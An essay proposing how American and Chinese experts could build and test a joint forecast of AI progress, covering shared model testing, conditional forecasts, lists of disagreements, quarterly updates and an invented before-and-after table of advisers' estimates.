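American and Chinese experts do not appear to have published a joint forecast of AI progress. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, but not a joint forecast. Both said the dialogue was meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House used the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement used "AI". Anyone drafting a joint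 forecast would need to settle what both sides meant, since American forecasters do not use "superintelligence" for AI in general.

Before a meeting planned for November in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release. The two countries had also agreed to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common testing methods would be a step towards shared measurements, even if neither government has forecasting in mind.

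Experts have been talking unofficially for longer. R. David Edelman, interviewed in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), has spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, says such talks have continued quietly despite growing tension. These talks could be a good place to start a joint forecast, because participants can change their minds without changing their government's position.

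China and the United States would have plenty to discuss in a joint forecast. The Chinese scholar Lu (2026), in *China-US AGI Development Should Not Be Framed as a Simple Binary Opposition*, thinks that AGI timelines are generally too optimistic and that industry has too much influence over definitions of AGI. One scholar does not represent China, and many Americans would agree with Lu. A joint forecast could show whether opinion divides along national lines.

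### A design for a joint forecast

A realistic joint forecast might combine agreed measurements, conditional statements and a list of disagreements. Experts would update it often and collect private estimates from each side before and after that side reads it.

The two sides could begin by running a fixed set of tasks on the same open-weight models. Each side would then test its own closed models while observers from the other watched. This would fail if either side hid its best model or made it perform badly. Results on office work or software might also be a poor guide to military strength. Experts could best use the measurements as a lower limit on what the other side can do.

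The experts would use these measurements to make conditional forecasts, such as how long a task AI could complete if developers used three times as much computing power with today's methods. Most of the conditions would never occur at full scale, so those forecasts would go untested. The experts could partly solve this by training small models with different amounts of computing power and checking the forecast for each. No government would have to adopt a risky policy to test a forecast, but the results might not hold for larger models or new methods.

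Where the experts still disagreed, the document would list each view, how many people from each country held it, and what evidence would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues want experts to separate disagreements about facts, models and values. This would also help negotiators, because two governments can settle a dispute about test results by running another test, but not a dispute about how much risk is acceptable. The list would be unreliable if officials told their experts how to vote. The experts could make that harder by voting secretly and publishing only national totals, though a government could still choose experts who already agreed with it.

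A yearly report would be too slow. If time horizons keep growing at their recent pace, they would grow about tenfold between annual reports, but only about 1.8 times between quarterly ones. Forecasts can go out of date even faster than this growth rate suggests. The February report quoted experts who saw an even chance of AI scoring 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems. By July, the United Nations panel reported a best score of 88% on the test's first three levels.

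Frequent updates could also set off repeated rounds of spending or accusations. Fixed publication dates would at least stop either government from delaying bad news. Officials approve IPCC summaries line by line, but negotiating a forecast that way would take longer than the forecast stayed useful, so the experts would have to publish without such approval.

The private estimates would test whether any of this changed what people believed. The Forecasting Research Institute already questions a panel of experts every month and has begun repeating old questions to see how answers move. A joint project could do the same with advisers to both governments, and also ask each side to guess the other's answer. An independent organisation would collect the answers and release only the medians. The results might look like this invented example, for the year an AI milestone arrives:

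| Median answer | Before reading the forecast | After reading it |
|---|---|---|
| American advisers' estimate | 2028 | 2029 |
| Chinese advisers' estimate | 2034 | 2031 |
| American guess at the Chinese estimate | 2028 | 2031 |
| Chinese guess at the American estimate | 2032 | 2029 |

The first two rows show the gap between the estimates narrowing from six years to two. The last two show each side learning what the other thinks, which is the second test for anchoring expectations. If those beliefs had not changed, the Americans would still have thought China was planning for 2028, and might have raced against a schedule China did not have. The third test would take longer, because the organisers would have to see whether the forecast held up after both sides had acted on it.

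News could also change the advisers' estimates, so the organisers should give the forecast to a random half of the advisers first and compare the two halves. With 20 people in each half and a standard deviation of three years in individual changes, the difference between the halves would have a standard error of about one year. The comparison could reliably detect only effects of roughly three years or more, unless the organisers recruited many more people.

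The test's main weakness is that advisers might lie, because a government willing to sign a forecast it did not believe could also tell its advisers to say they had been persuaded. The organisers could also ask advisers to predict events in the next few months and reward accuracy, but that would not show what the advisers thought about 2031. They could also compare the answers with spending, much as the CIA suggested watching Soviet food stores. If Chinese advisers moved their estimate from 2034 to 2031 and China's plans for chips and power stations stayed the same, either the advisers did not believe the new estimate or the people who set the budgets had not listened to them.
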